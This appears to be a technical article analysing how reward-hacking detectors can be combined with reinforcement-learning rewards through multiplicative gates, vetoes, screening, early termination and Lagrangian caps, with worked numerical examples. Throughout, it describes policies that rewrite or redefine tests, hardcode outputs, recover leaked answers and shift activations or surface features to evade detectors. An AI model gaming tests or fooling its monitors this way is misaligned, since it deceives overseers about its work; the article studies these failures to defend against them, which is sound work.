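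| F | hack, flagged | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.01 | −0.245 |
| G | hack, flagged | 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.165 |
| H | hack, missed | 0.3 | 0.70 | +0.35 | 0.49 | +0.235 |
| | All hacks together | | | +0.05 | | −0.175 |

At γ = 1, the hacks' total advantage is +0.05, compared with +0.39 under a proportional penalty at λ = 1. Each hack earns the same reward under both rules, but honest failures lose nothing under the gate. This keeps the group's mean higher, which lowers the hacks' advantage. Squaring the factor makes the hacks' total negative.

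However, both flagged hacks still rank above the honest failures. Hack F gets −0.25, while C, D and E get −0.35. Raising γ narrows this gap but can't reverse it, because an honest failure earns zero and multiplying a hack's reward by a positive factor can't take it below zero. By contrast, a fixed penalty of λ = 2 puts F one point below C. A soft gate can therefore teach a policy to prefer an honest solution to a hack, but not an honest failure to a hack.

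### Problems the policy cannot solve

This limitation matters most on hard problems, where a group may contain no honest solution. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and one hack passes, and the detector gives the hack a score of 0.99. The gate cuts the hack's reward to 0.01, and its advantage is only +0.009. But if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny, the advantage becomes +2.65, the same as without a detector. The division here cancels any factor above zero, just as it can cancel λ.

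Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between honest solutions. If all eight attempts are honest and pass, four with a detector score of 0.1 and four with 0.2, their advantages before the division are +0.05 and −0.05. The division turns these into +1 and −1, as large as the advantages in a group with four passes and four failures. Training then pushes the policy as strongly to lower its detector score from 0.2 to 0.1 as it normally does to solve the problem.

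A soft gate is therefore a poor match for GRPO when it divides by each group's standard deviation. Dropping the division solves both problems, and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead greatly reduces them. It also helps to set the factor to 0 when the detector's score is above a high cut-off and to 1 when it is below a low one, since this removes the reward for obvious hacks and ignores small differences in score among honest attempts.

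Even without the division, any reduction in the detector's score raises the reward for an attempt that passes. The policy can therefore increase its reward by changing its comments, layout or variable names, if these affect the detector, without improving the solution.

### Negative rewards and failed attempts

Multiplication works as intended only when the task reward is zero or positive. Suppose a failed attempt earns −1 and the reward is multiplied by one minus the detector's score. A score of 0.1 changes the reward to −0.9, but a score of 0.9 changes it to −0.1. A policy that is likely to fail would then get a higher reward by looking as suspicious as possible.

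When a reward has several parts, multiplying it by a detector's verdict can accidentally favor misbehavior. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) multiplies a sum of rewards and penalties by two yes-or-no checks, one for invented tool calls and one for format, so a response that fails either check earns zero. But the sum includes a penalty of 0.4 for each retrieval fault. An unsafe answer with one such fault would earn −0.4 if it passed both checks and 0 if it broke the required format. Adding a constant to make all task rewards non-negative prevents this, as does applying the checks only to positive totals.

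Multiplying the advantage instead of the reward causes the same problem. About half of all advantages are negative, so multiplying by a small factor would discourage suspicious failures less. The gate has to act on the reward, before the algorithm subtracts the group's mean.

Another drawback is that the detector's score has no effect on the reward for failed attempts. In the example group, E has a score of 0.6 and C a score of 0.1, but both get −0.35. If E were a failed attempt to tamper with the tests, the update would penalize it no more than an honest mistake. A gate on a pass-or-fail reward would have had no effect on the failed hacks that Wu and Tang saw early in training.

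The low hack rates of Wu and Tang's multiplicative variant depend on a factor that turns negative, so they are not evidence for a soft gate. At α = 1, where the factor stays positive, a hack with a detector score one standard deviation above the mean still earns about 0.94 points instead of 3.5. That is nearly twice what an honest program earns for compiling but failing the tests, which may explain why hacking remained so common at that setting.

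Wu and Tang's results do suggest that multiplication harms honest work less than addition does. They also trained with each variant in a setting where the model could not edit the tests, so any loss of accuracy had no offsetting benefit. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of problems without an intervention, 15.0% with the multiplicative variant and 12.7% with the additive one. Wu and Tang consider these differences to be within sampling variation, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the algebra.

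### A penalty that depends on success

Research on answer length offers a more general argument for multiplication. Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer than necessary, and subtracting a length penalty can teach the policy to give short, wrong answers. Some developers therefore penalize length only when the answer is correct. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that multiplication generalizes this conditional penalty.

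Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the reward by

S = 1 / (1 + α·length / average length in the group)

When the task reward is 0 or 1, multiplying by S is the same as subtracting 1 − S from correct answers only. When the task reward can take values in between, as with partial credit, a penalty on correct answers only needs a threshold for what counts as correct, and the reward jumps at that threshold. Multiplication avoids the jump because the amount it subtracts is proportional to the task reward. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for a length penalty, using a learned reward model. All of them gave lower task rewards than training without the penalty, while multiplication matched the task reward of training without it.

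They also split the unnormalized advantage into three parts. For a detector, S is 1 − s, and the advantage is

R·(S − mean of S) + (mean of S)·(R − mean of R) − covariance of R and S

Only the first part depends on how the rollout's score compares with the others' scores. Because this part is multiplied by R, it is zero for a failed attempt and largest for a full success. The second part is the ordinary task signal, scaled down by the average factor. The third part is the same for the whole group. For hack F, the parts add up to −0.51 + 0.23 + 0.03 = −0.25, as in the table. With an additive penalty, the score has the same weight in every rollout's advantage, so the policy can learn from the score even when all attempts fail.

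At each of several values of λ, the additive length penalty quickly shortened answers and lowered task performance, while multiplication did not. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 57.1% and averaged 11,079 tokens per answer. When trained with the multiplicative rule, it scored 60.1% and averaged 7,923 tokens.

But Li and colleagues still had to choose α, and their values ranged from 0.33 for mathematics and code to 0.00133 for chat. They ran a short calibration phase and chose the largest α at which an answer with the best reward and average length almost always kept a non-negative advantage. A developer could calibrate γ in the same way, by requiring that an honest pass with a typical score keep a non-negative advantage. No setting can guarantee this when every attempt in a group succeeds, because some successes must fall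 below the mean. Li and colleagues drop such groups from training.

The argument about incentives also applies to detectors, but the results may not, because a policy can lower a detector's score without behaving better. Length doesn't have this problem, since a program can count tokens exactly and a policy can reduce its measured length only by writing less.

### VARL

The most direct comparison of a product with a sum comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains two models together. The policy attempts tasks, while a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations. The reward is

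r = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) · D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. The expected reward is then the pass rate times the average factor among outputs that pass.

Damani and colleagues derive two conditions on the factor from this. Its average must be positive, since otherwise a higher pass rate would lower the expected reward. Its range must also be limited, so that a few extreme values don't dominate the update. They compare four functions of D, and only D itself meets both conditions. The log-odds of D, for example, has no upper or lower limit, and it is −1.39 when D = 0.2, so a correct output would earn less than an incorrect one, which earns zero. A detector's 1 − s lies between 0 and 1 and meets both conditions unless the detector gives every passing output a score of 1.

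Since the factor has no effect on failed outputs, they train the discriminator only on outputs that pass. They mix recent outputs with older ones to keep the discriminator from forgetting earlier patterns, and pause its training when its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the cancellation described above doesn't affect their results.

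One of their tasks, Countdown-Code, is open to reward hacking. The policy must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return one file with its solution and another with the test, which it should leave unchanged. The training reward comes from running the returned test, so the policy can pass by rewriting it. Damani and colleagues measure true accuracy with the original test and define the hack rate as the difference between the two pass rates.

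They started from a 3-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to imitate the demonstrations. Further training with the test result as the only reward led to hack rates above 96%, both without a KL penalty and with one at β = 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, the hack rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the original test. Hacking appeared briefly around step 30, then fell to almost zero. The researchers suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognize them as the policy's outputs.

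On two other tasks, the discriminator preserved style. In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as human programmers make. Training on tests alone reached similar accuracy by rewriting whole programs. In story writing, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the win rate alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.

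To test whether multiplying matters, Damani and colleagues instead added D to the result of the check (1 or 0). This made little difference in bug fixing, since a small edit that looks human is also a reasonable way to fix a bug. On Countdown-Code, the product did much better than the sum. Under the sum, a hack that passes the check still earns 1 even if the discriminator recognizes it with certainty (D = 0), while an honest attempt that passes 20% of the time and gets D = 0.5 earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average. Under the product, the hack earns 0 and the honest attempt averages 0.1.

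But this comparison tried only one weight for the sum. By the break-even condition for additive penalties, the discriminator's term would need a weight above 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 to give honest work a higher total reward than hacking in this example. A sum with a weight of 2 or 3 might also have prevented hacking. The product worked without a search for the right weight, but the experiment doesn't show that every sum would have failed.

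The discriminator is also not a misbehavior detector as such. It recognizes departures from the demonstrations, whether these are good or bad. Here, 10% of the demonstrations themselves contained hacks. An ideal discriminator would give a type of output the value

D = share among demonstrations / (share among demonstrations + share among the policy's outputs)

If half of the policy's passing outputs were hacks, this formula would give hacks a D of 0.17. But if only 1% were hacks, it would give hacks 0.91 and honest solutions 0.48, which would favor hacking. The low final hack rate suggests that the trained discriminator did not follow the formula exactly, perhaps because hacks in the demonstrations looked different from the policy's own. Before relying on this method, a developer should remove hacks from the demonstrations.

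A policy can adapt to irrelevant features that the discriminator relies on. In the story-writing task, the discriminator relied heavily on length when it read full stories, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Training was more stable when the discriminator read short summaries of plot, characters and style instead.

### A gate with a trained exploitation detector

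Beigi and colleagues use a factor that is closer to a misbehavior detector. Their task reward comes from a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit by writing answers that score well without being good. They train a "Hacker" model to find such answers and an "Auditor" to recognize them from the reward model's activations. They then freeze the Auditor and, in a new training run, multiply the reward for each answer by p^γ, where p is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine.

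On coding tasks with visible tests, ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B led to gaming, such as hardcoded outputs, in 56.9% of answers. With the gate, the rate was 18.4%, and the share of problems solved on hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers without a gate left a gaming rate of 32.3%, so the gate contributed something beyond the extra data. The baselines did not include a subtracted penalty, so the results don't show whether multiplication was better than subtraction.

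With γ = 3, the gate let genuine high-scoring answers in coding keep 80.5% of their reward, while exploits kept 7.3%. If a gate had the same effect in the running example, honest work would yield more reward than an exploit wherever p is above 0.073/0.805, or about 0.09. The best γ was 2 for flattery and excessive length. In all three cases, raising γ above its best value reduced exploitation further but began to suppress genuine answers.

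The gate also reordered the genuine answers. The rank correlation between their rewards before and after gating was 0.75 in coding and 0.58 in the flattery task (1 would mean the order didn't change). Some of this reordering may correct the reward model's own mistakes, but it shows that a soft gate gives the detector a lot of influence over answers with nothing wrong in them.

### Adding logarithms

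The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a developer can also combine signals by adding log-transformed rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a rule for two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They call a response good in one respect if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two responses' rewards into the probability of this preference. The combined reward is

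u = log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂)

The sum of the transformed rewards equals the log-probability that the response is good in both respects, so it acts as a logical "and". For example, one response might have a 90% chance of being good in each respect, and another might have chances of 45% and 99%. Their untransformed rewards have the same sum, but their probabilities of being good in both respects are 0.81 and 0.45. With a KL weight of 1, training on the transformed sum makes the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's about 1.8 times what it was in the reference model.

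In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum produced more responses that were better in both respects than the starting model's typical responses. It beat the best weighted sum of untransformed rewards at every level of drift from the starting model.

The product only approximates the probability that a response is both correct and honest, because it assumes that the two judgments are independent for any given response. If one ambiguous line of code makes a solution either both correct and honest or neither, and each has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 50%, but the product is 25%. The same error arises when a developer multiplies the factors from several detectors that react to the same evidence. Using only the smallest factor avoids counting that evidence more than once.

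Logarithms also work poorly with pass-or-fail tests. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a failed attempt needs a small substitute reward, such as 0.01. In the example group, log R + log(1 − s) then averages −1.29 for the hacks and −3.08 for the honest attempts, because each failure lowers the sum by 4.6. Unlike the plain product, the transformed sum lets the detector's score affect failed attempts, but it penalizes honest failure much more than a caught hack. It is better suited to combining graded scores, where a poor attempt still has some chance of being good.

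## Vetoing or discarding flagged attempts

Vetoing and screening both withhold the reward from a flagged attempt. A vetoed attempt stays in its group as a failure, so the update makes it less likely whenever another attempt in the group earns a reward. Screening instead removes the attempt before the algorithm computes the group's average reward, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages it.

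### When honest work beats a hack under a veto

Under a veto, a hack keeps its reward of 1 only if the detector misses it, which happens with probability 1 − t. An honest attempt must pass the tests and also avoid a false flag, so it earns p(1 − f) on average. Honest work pays better when

p(1 − f) > 1 − t

As with a large penalty floored at zero, an honest attempt earns 0.33 and a hack 0.20 in the running example, but hacking earns more at p = 0.1. The rewards are equal at p = 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The starting model of Wong and colleagues solved 20% of the hard problems, so with this detector, hacking would initially earn slightly more than an honest attempt on a typical hard problem.

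A veto has no penalty weight to increase, so only a better detector or easier problems will help. The detector's true positive rate must exceed 1 − p(1 − f), which is 0.67 at p = 0.35, about 0.91 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

Lowering the cut-off can be worthwhile even if it adds many false flags. Suppose a lower cut-off raises t from 0.8 to 0.95 and f from 0.05 to 0.2. Honest work then earns more than hacking wherever p is above 0.0625, compared with 0.21 before. At p = 0.35, an honest attempt earns 0.28, a little less than before but still far more than the 0.05 a hack earns.

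### Comparison with a penalty of the same size

When a pass earns a task reward of 1, a fixed penalty of λ = 1 gives a flagged pass zero reward, just as the veto does. The two rules differ only on flagged failures, which earn −1 under the penalty and 0 under the veto. An honest attempt therefore averages p − f = 0.30 under the penalty and 0.33 under the veto. The difference, f(1 − p), comes from honest failures that are falsely flagged. But the veto doesn't punish a hack that fails.

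The difference can be larger in practice. Wong and colleagues give 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. With a simulated detector that is right 90% of the time, they put the expected reward at 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt with a 35% chance of solving the problem. The 1.25 figure matches a 3-point penalty on every false flag, including those on failed attempts. If the penalty applied only to attempts that passed, honest attempts would average about 1.45, and hacks would still average 0.8.

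### The two rules in a single group

The table applies both rules to the eight example rollouts. It includes the rewards under a penalty of λ = 1 for comparison.

| Rollout | Behavior | Reward, penalty λ = 1 | Reward, veto | Advantage, veto | Advantage, screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest, passes | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.4 |
| B | honest, passes | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.4 |
| C | honest, fails | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.6 |
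| D | honest, fails | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.6 |
| E | honest, fails, false flag | −1 | 0 | −0.375 | none |
| F | hack, flagged | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | none |
| G | hack, flagged | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | none |
| H | hack, missed | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.4 |
| | All hacks together | | | −0.125 | +0.4 |

The veto gives flagged hacks and honest failures the same advantage, −0.375. The missed hack H is reinforced as strongly as the honest solutions, but the combined negative advantage of the two caught hacks is larger than H's positive advantage, so the update moves slightly away from hacking.

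Under screening, the five remaining rollouts have a mean reward of 0.6. The honest failures C and D get −0.6, while the flagged hacks get nothing. H is the only hack left, so the hacks' total is positive and the update moves the policy towards hacking.

Screening does less damage than a veto when the detector wrongly flags a correct solution. If the detector had flagged A instead of E, the veto would have given A an advantage of −0.25 and discouraged a working program, while screening would only have discarded the example.

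The result also depends on whether the developer excludes flagged rollouts before or after computing the group's average reward. If the developer only sets their advantages to zero afterward, their rewards still count toward the mean, which stays at 0.625. The honest failures C and D then get advantages of −0.625 because the algorithm still compares them with the hacks.

### Why screening has no break-even point

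Every hack that survives screening earns a reward of 1, while the surviving honest attempts earn p on average. A surviving hack therefore scores above average unless every other survivor also earns 1, however accurate the detector is. Screening reduces the number of hacks that the update reinforces, but it never makes hacking the worse choice.

One measure of the pressure towards hacking is the average advantage of a hack minus that of an honest attempt, counting removed rollouts as zero. In a large group, this gap is +0.65 without a detector and −0.13 under a veto, whatever the share of hacks. Under screening, it is +0.13 when hacks are rare, so hacking spreads about five times more slowly than it would without a detector. But the gap rises to +0.45 when 90% of rollouts are hacks, because most of the remaining rollouts are then hacks, and they raise the average reward that honest attempts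 are compared with.

With a perfect detector, the gap under screening is zero, so the update neither teaches the policy to hack nor teaches it to stop. Hacking can still increase if the policy learns a related behavior from the remaining rollouts. For example, a program might solve the problem correctly and also redefine the test function. A detector that flags only false passes would keep this rollout, and the update would reinforce both the solution and the redefinition.

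The weak signal from screening has a benefit, because it also puts less pressure on the policy to evade the detector. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are hacks and the detector flags six. A veto gives the two missed hacks an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25, so the update rewards only avoiding the flag. Screening discards the six flagged attempts and leaves two with equal rewards, so there is no update. Wong and colleagues found that screening prevented the policy from shifting its activations to evade a probe, although the policy still learned to hack in some runs.

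### Hard problems and smaller batches

On problems that the policy can't solve, a veto and screening have the same effect. In a group with seven honest failures and one hack, if the detector catches the hack, no rollout earns a reward under either rule, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the detector misses the hack, it gets an advantage of +0.875, as a lone success would. A hack that the detector catches 80% of the time is therefore reinforced in the other 20% of such groups and never discouraged.

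This is still an improvement on a soft gate, since dividing by the standard deviation can't magnify a reward of exactly zero.

Such groups can be common. At p = 0.01, 93% of groups with seven honest attempts contain no honest success. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training language-model agents on several kinds of task at once, reports that 82.66% of its feature-development tasks had no successful attempt in an initial trial. In one early run in its CodeWorld environment, attempts that recovered the reference solution from leftover files made up 12.33% of all attempts but 42.84% of those with a positive reward. The developers responded by removing the leaks. If they had instead used a detector that missed a fifth of these hacks, the hacks would still have made up a noticeable share of the successes.

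When the detector flags every rollout in a group, a veto sets all eight rewards to zero and produces no update. Screening leaves no rollouts to average, so the code has to skip the group explicitly. If screening leaves only one rollout, there is also no update, because its reward equals the average and its advantage is zero.

Screening also shrinks the batch. The share of rollouts it removes is t times the share of hacks plus f times the share of honest attempts. The table shows the effect of the example's detector on a batch of 256 rollouts, the size Wong and colleagues used.

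| Share of hacks in the batch | Rollouts removed | Rollouts left | Share of hacks among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 241 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 51 | 205 | 5% |
| 90% | 186 | 70 | 65% |

If the training code averages the update over the remaining rollouts, each missed hack gets more weight as more rollouts are removed. Dividing by the original batch size prevents this but makes the update smaller. Sampling replacements keeps the batch full, but it takes more computation and doesn't change the proportion of hacks among the rollouts that are kept. It is safer to pause the run when the share of removed rollouts rises sharply, because most of those that remain may by then be hacks.

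### Use in recent model training

Several developers describe one of these rules in reports on models released in 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 501-billion-parameter model trained with more than 100 million rollouts. In its software-engineering tasks, a judge examined the code and tests only for submissions that had passed, and any that it classed as a successful hack received zero reward. Under a veto, checking only the passes doesn't change the rewards, because failures already earn zero. In the example group, it would avoid three of the eight detector calls.

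For most coding tasks in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a grader agent examines all attempts in a group together whenever some pass and some fail. It can read the repository and run further tests. When it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, the training code sets that attempt's reward to zero and recomputes the group's mean. The advantage is the reward minus this mean, without division by the standard deviation, so up to this point the procedure matches the veto column in the table. A later step shifts some of the positive advantage towards better-written solutions.

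The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the training of both MiMo models. This doesn't show how much the veto contributed, because the developers had already cleaned the environments repeatedly, until an agent built to find exploits could no longer find any. The figure also excludes hacks that the grader missed. When the grader returns no usable answer, the original advantages stand, so a hack keeps its reward.

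The same developers use a form of screening for smaller faults, such as malformed tool calls. In a rollout with a positive advantage, they remove only the flagged tokens from the update and spread the lost advantage over the others. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are faulty and the advantage is +0.4, the remaining 950 each get about +0.42. In a rollout with a negative advantage, they penalize the flagged tokens more than the rest. Removing only the flagged tokens would work badly for a hack. If a program passed only because one line disabled the tests, the update would skip that line but still reinforce the rest of the program.

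*IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for command-line agents, instead describes screening the collected trajectories, excluding confirmed hacks from training and optionally setting aside suspicious cases for review. Some of these trajectories serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, where exclusion is the natural choice because the model learns by imitating examples and a reward of zero would have no effect. In reinforcement learning, excluding a hack gives up the chance to discourage it.

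Not every developer zeroes the reward. The Qwen Team's detector in *The Verification Horizon* applied a penalty to individual tokens during training .

### Replacing one score with another

An earlier rule replaced the reward with the detector's score. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model had difficulty learning both. The reward was the safety score if staff had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

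On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off caught 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of its flags were correct. The developers therefore accepted many misses to keep false flags rare, and relied on the tags to cover the riskiest prompts. Before training, they converted the scores to log-odds and standardized them, partly to balance the reward against the KL penalty.

Unlike a veto, this rule gives safer flagged responses a higher reward. A response with a safety score of 0.14 earns more than one with 0.05, so the policy can learn to become gradually safer even when all its attempts are below the cut-off. But the reward jumps at the cut-off. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16.

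The jump can also give a safer response a lower reward. If the helpfulness score is 0.05, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers the reward from 0.14 to 0.05. Using the lower of the two scores for flagged responses would prevent this.

Replacement offers a way to repair the veto on hard problems. Instead of zero, a flagged rollout can receive −v, which is worse than an honest failure. Honest work then pays better when

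v > ((1 − t) − p(1 − f)) / (t − f)

The value of v must be above 0.14 at p = 0.1 and above about 0.27 at p = 0. Replacing the reward punishes false flags less than subtracting a penalty does, because a falsely flagged failure loses only v. With a subtracted penalty of 1.33, the amount needed at p = 0, an empty file earns more than honest work when p is below 0.067. With replacement at v = 0.27, that happens only when p is below about 0.014.

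### Ending the attempt at the first violation

A veto takes effect after the rollout is finished. When an agent works over many turns, the developer can instead end the rollout at the first violation, which saves the compute the remaining turns would have used. The agent loses the reward it would have earned by continuing, so stopping early deters violations only if that reward is positive.

Write V for the reward the agent expects from continuing without a violation, g for what it gains from the violation before the rollout ends, and e for the reward it receives at the end. Termination deters the violation when

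V > g + e

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for tasks with known constraints. If the reward for termination is low enough, the best policy for the task with early termination is also the best policy that respects the constraints.

For a coding agent rewarded only for passing the tests, V is about p. On a problem it can't solve, the agent therefore loses nothing if the rollout is terminated with zero reward. Ending the rollout after a hack has earned its reward doesn't remove that reward, so the developer must also withhold it.

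Ending the rollout when a violation is detected can even give the agent a reason to commit one. Suppose each command carries a penalty of 0.01, and the agent expects to need 40 more commands for a 35% chance of earning a reward of 1. Continuing has an expected return of 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, so the agent does better by committing a violation that ends the rollout with no further penalty.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this effect in a three-state environment. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third that ends the episode. It should keep moving between the first two if every step earns +1, and enter the third at once if every step earns −1. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same problem in a simulated pendulum-balancing task, where ending the episode as early as possible was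 a locally optimal solution. It warns that earlier work had given too little attention to the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

Robotics researchers avoid this by rewarding every additional step. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a four-legged robot, adds a bonus of 0.5 per time step and raises any negative total to zero. The equivalent for a language-model agent is to remove per-step penalties or to set the reward at termination below the worst outcome of continuing.

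Strict termination can also stop learning altogether. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a walking robot under more than 60 constraints. When any violation ended the episode's rewards, the robot earned a total reward of zero. Early in training, almost any movement broke some constraint, and the reward did not distinguish less serious violations from more serious ones. Sun and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent stopped at its first violation explores only a small part of its environment.

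Chane-Sane and colleagues solved this by reducing future rewards in proportion to the violation, up to a set maximum. The maximum was 100% for constraints that should never be broken, such as collisions of the robot's body, and rose from 5% to 25% during training for the others. The robot earned an average total reward of 683 and broke its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for an established constrained method.

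A simulator measures these constraints exactly, but a detector that judges each action of a language-model agent makes mistakes, and they accumulate over a long rollout. If it wrongly stops an honest agent at 1% of steps, only 67% of honest rollouts run for 40 steps without being stopped, and the expected reward of honest work falls from 0.35 to about 0.23.

Termination is therefore most suitable for violations that a program can recognize with certainty. *Maco-RL* trained a language model on personal-assistant tasks that awarded partial credit. A lenient judge penalized invalid tool calls too little, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The developers then ended a rollout at the first malformed call and gave it zero reward, so the agent also lost its partial credit. Training remained stable for the next 100 steps, but they had also tightened other checks and shortened the rollouts,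 so termination may not fully explain the improvement.

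## Capping the rate of flagged behavior

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the highest acceptable rate of flagged behavior, d, and the training procedure searches for a penalty weight that keeps the policy's flagged rate at or below d. With a penalty, a gate or a veto, the developer instead sets the strength of the rule and finds out afterward how much flagged behavior remains.

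### The constrained problem

The developer wants the policy that solves

maximize mean(R) subject to mean(flag) ≤ d

This is a simple case of a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) takes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each move. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. A policy is feasible if its expected total for each cost stays within that cost's limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Here a whole rollout counts as one step. Its cost is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the flagged rate.

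The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

L = mean(R) − λ·(mean(flag) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The policy is chosen to maximize L, and λ is chosen to minimize it. If the flagged rate is above d, raising λ can lower L without limit, so no policy that breaks the cap can be the solution. If the flagged rate is below d, L is smallest at λ = 0, and only the task reward counts. For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy maximizes the mean of R − λ·flag. This is the same objective as with the fixed additive penalty, except that λ now changes during training.

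In the running example, let h be the share of rollouts that are hacks. The mean task reward is 0.35 + 0.65h and the flagged rate is 0.05 + 0.75h. With a cap of d = 0.10, the best policy hacks in 6.7% of rollouts and earns a mean reward of 0.393. Raising the cap by 0.01 allows another 1.3 percentage points of hacking and adds 0.0087 to the reward. Dividing the increase in reward by the increase in the cap gives 0.87, the break-even penalty. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, likewise describe the best multiplier as a shadow price, the rate at which reward rises as the limit is loosened slightly.

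At λ = 0.87, hacking and honest work earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor a hacking rate of 6.7% over any other. A KL penalty removes this problem because it makes the best policy's odds of hacking change smoothly with λ. Chittepu and colleagues show that the policy's expected cost never increases as λ rises. Suppose the reference model hacks 1% of the time and β = 0.1. The trained policy would hack about 14% of the time at λ = 0.5, 6.7% at λ = 0.61 and 1% at λ = 0.87. The weight that meets the cap is now 0.61, below the break-even value of 0.87, because the KL penalty also discourages hacking.

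### Three updates by hand

Training alternates between the policy and the weight:

1. Sample a batch of rollouts and record the task reward and flag of each.
2. Compute r = R − λ·flag and update the policy on the resulting advantages.
3. Compute the batch's flagged rate F and replace λ with λ + η·(F − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast the weight moves.
4. Repeat with the new policy and the new weight.

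The table shows the running example with d = 0.10 and η = 1, starting from λ = 0.6 and a policy that hacks in 30% of rollouts. On average, a hack earns 0.65 − 0.75λ more than an honest attempt. For illustration, we assume that each policy update adds twice this amount to the log-odds of hacking.

| Update | λ | Share of hacks | Flagged rate | Hack's reward minus honest reward | New λ | New share of hacks |
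|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.275 | +0.20 | 0.78 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 39% | 0.343 | +0.07 | 1.02 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 42% | 0.367 | −0.11 | 1.28 | 37% |

Hacking increases in the first two updates, although the flagged rate is far above the cap, because λ is still below 0.87. Hacking first falls in the third update, by which time λ has reached 1.28. λ keeps rising while the flagged rate exceeds 0.10. On the same assumptions, it peaks at 1.67 after six updates, when fewer than 4% of rollouts are hacks.

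λ falls more slowly than it rose. Even a fully honest policy has a flagged rate of 0.05, so λ can fall by at most 0.05 per update and needs at least 16 updates to return to 0.87. During this time the penalty is larger than necessary. When λ reaches 0.87, the flagged rate is still below the cap, so λ keeps falling. Hacking then yields more reward than honest behavior, even after the penalty, and the cycle restarts.

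### Damping the oscillation

Such cycles are a general property of the method. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains them with control theory. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It works like a heater whose power depends on how long the room has been cold, not on how cold it is now. The weight therefore lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost and peaks only when the cost has fallen back to its limit, as in the example.

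To fix this, Stooke and colleagues add two terms to λ. A proportional term depends on the current violation, F − d, and a derivative term depends on how fast the cost is changing. In the example, a proportional term of 2·(F − d) would add 0.35 to λ at the first update. The weight would be 0.95 instead of 0.60, already high enough to discourage hacking, and the extra 0.35 would disappear as soon as the flagged rate returned to the cap. In the equations of motion they derive, the proportional term acts like friction on a spring. The derivative term allows an earlier response to changes but can cause instability. On a simulated robot task where the cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary method, the combined controller damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

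Measurement noise limits how strong these terms can be. In a batch of 256 rollouts, a flagged rate of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.019, so a proportional term of 2·(F − d) would shift λ by about 0.04 by chance. A derivative term is even more sensitive to noise because it takes the difference between two noisy measurements. Averaging the flagged rate over several batches reduces the noise but adds delay. A smaller η also reduces the overshoot, but more violations happen before the penalty is large enough.

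Achiam and colleagues avoid the multiplier's slow adjustment by building the cap into each policy update. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, looks for the update with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. They prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

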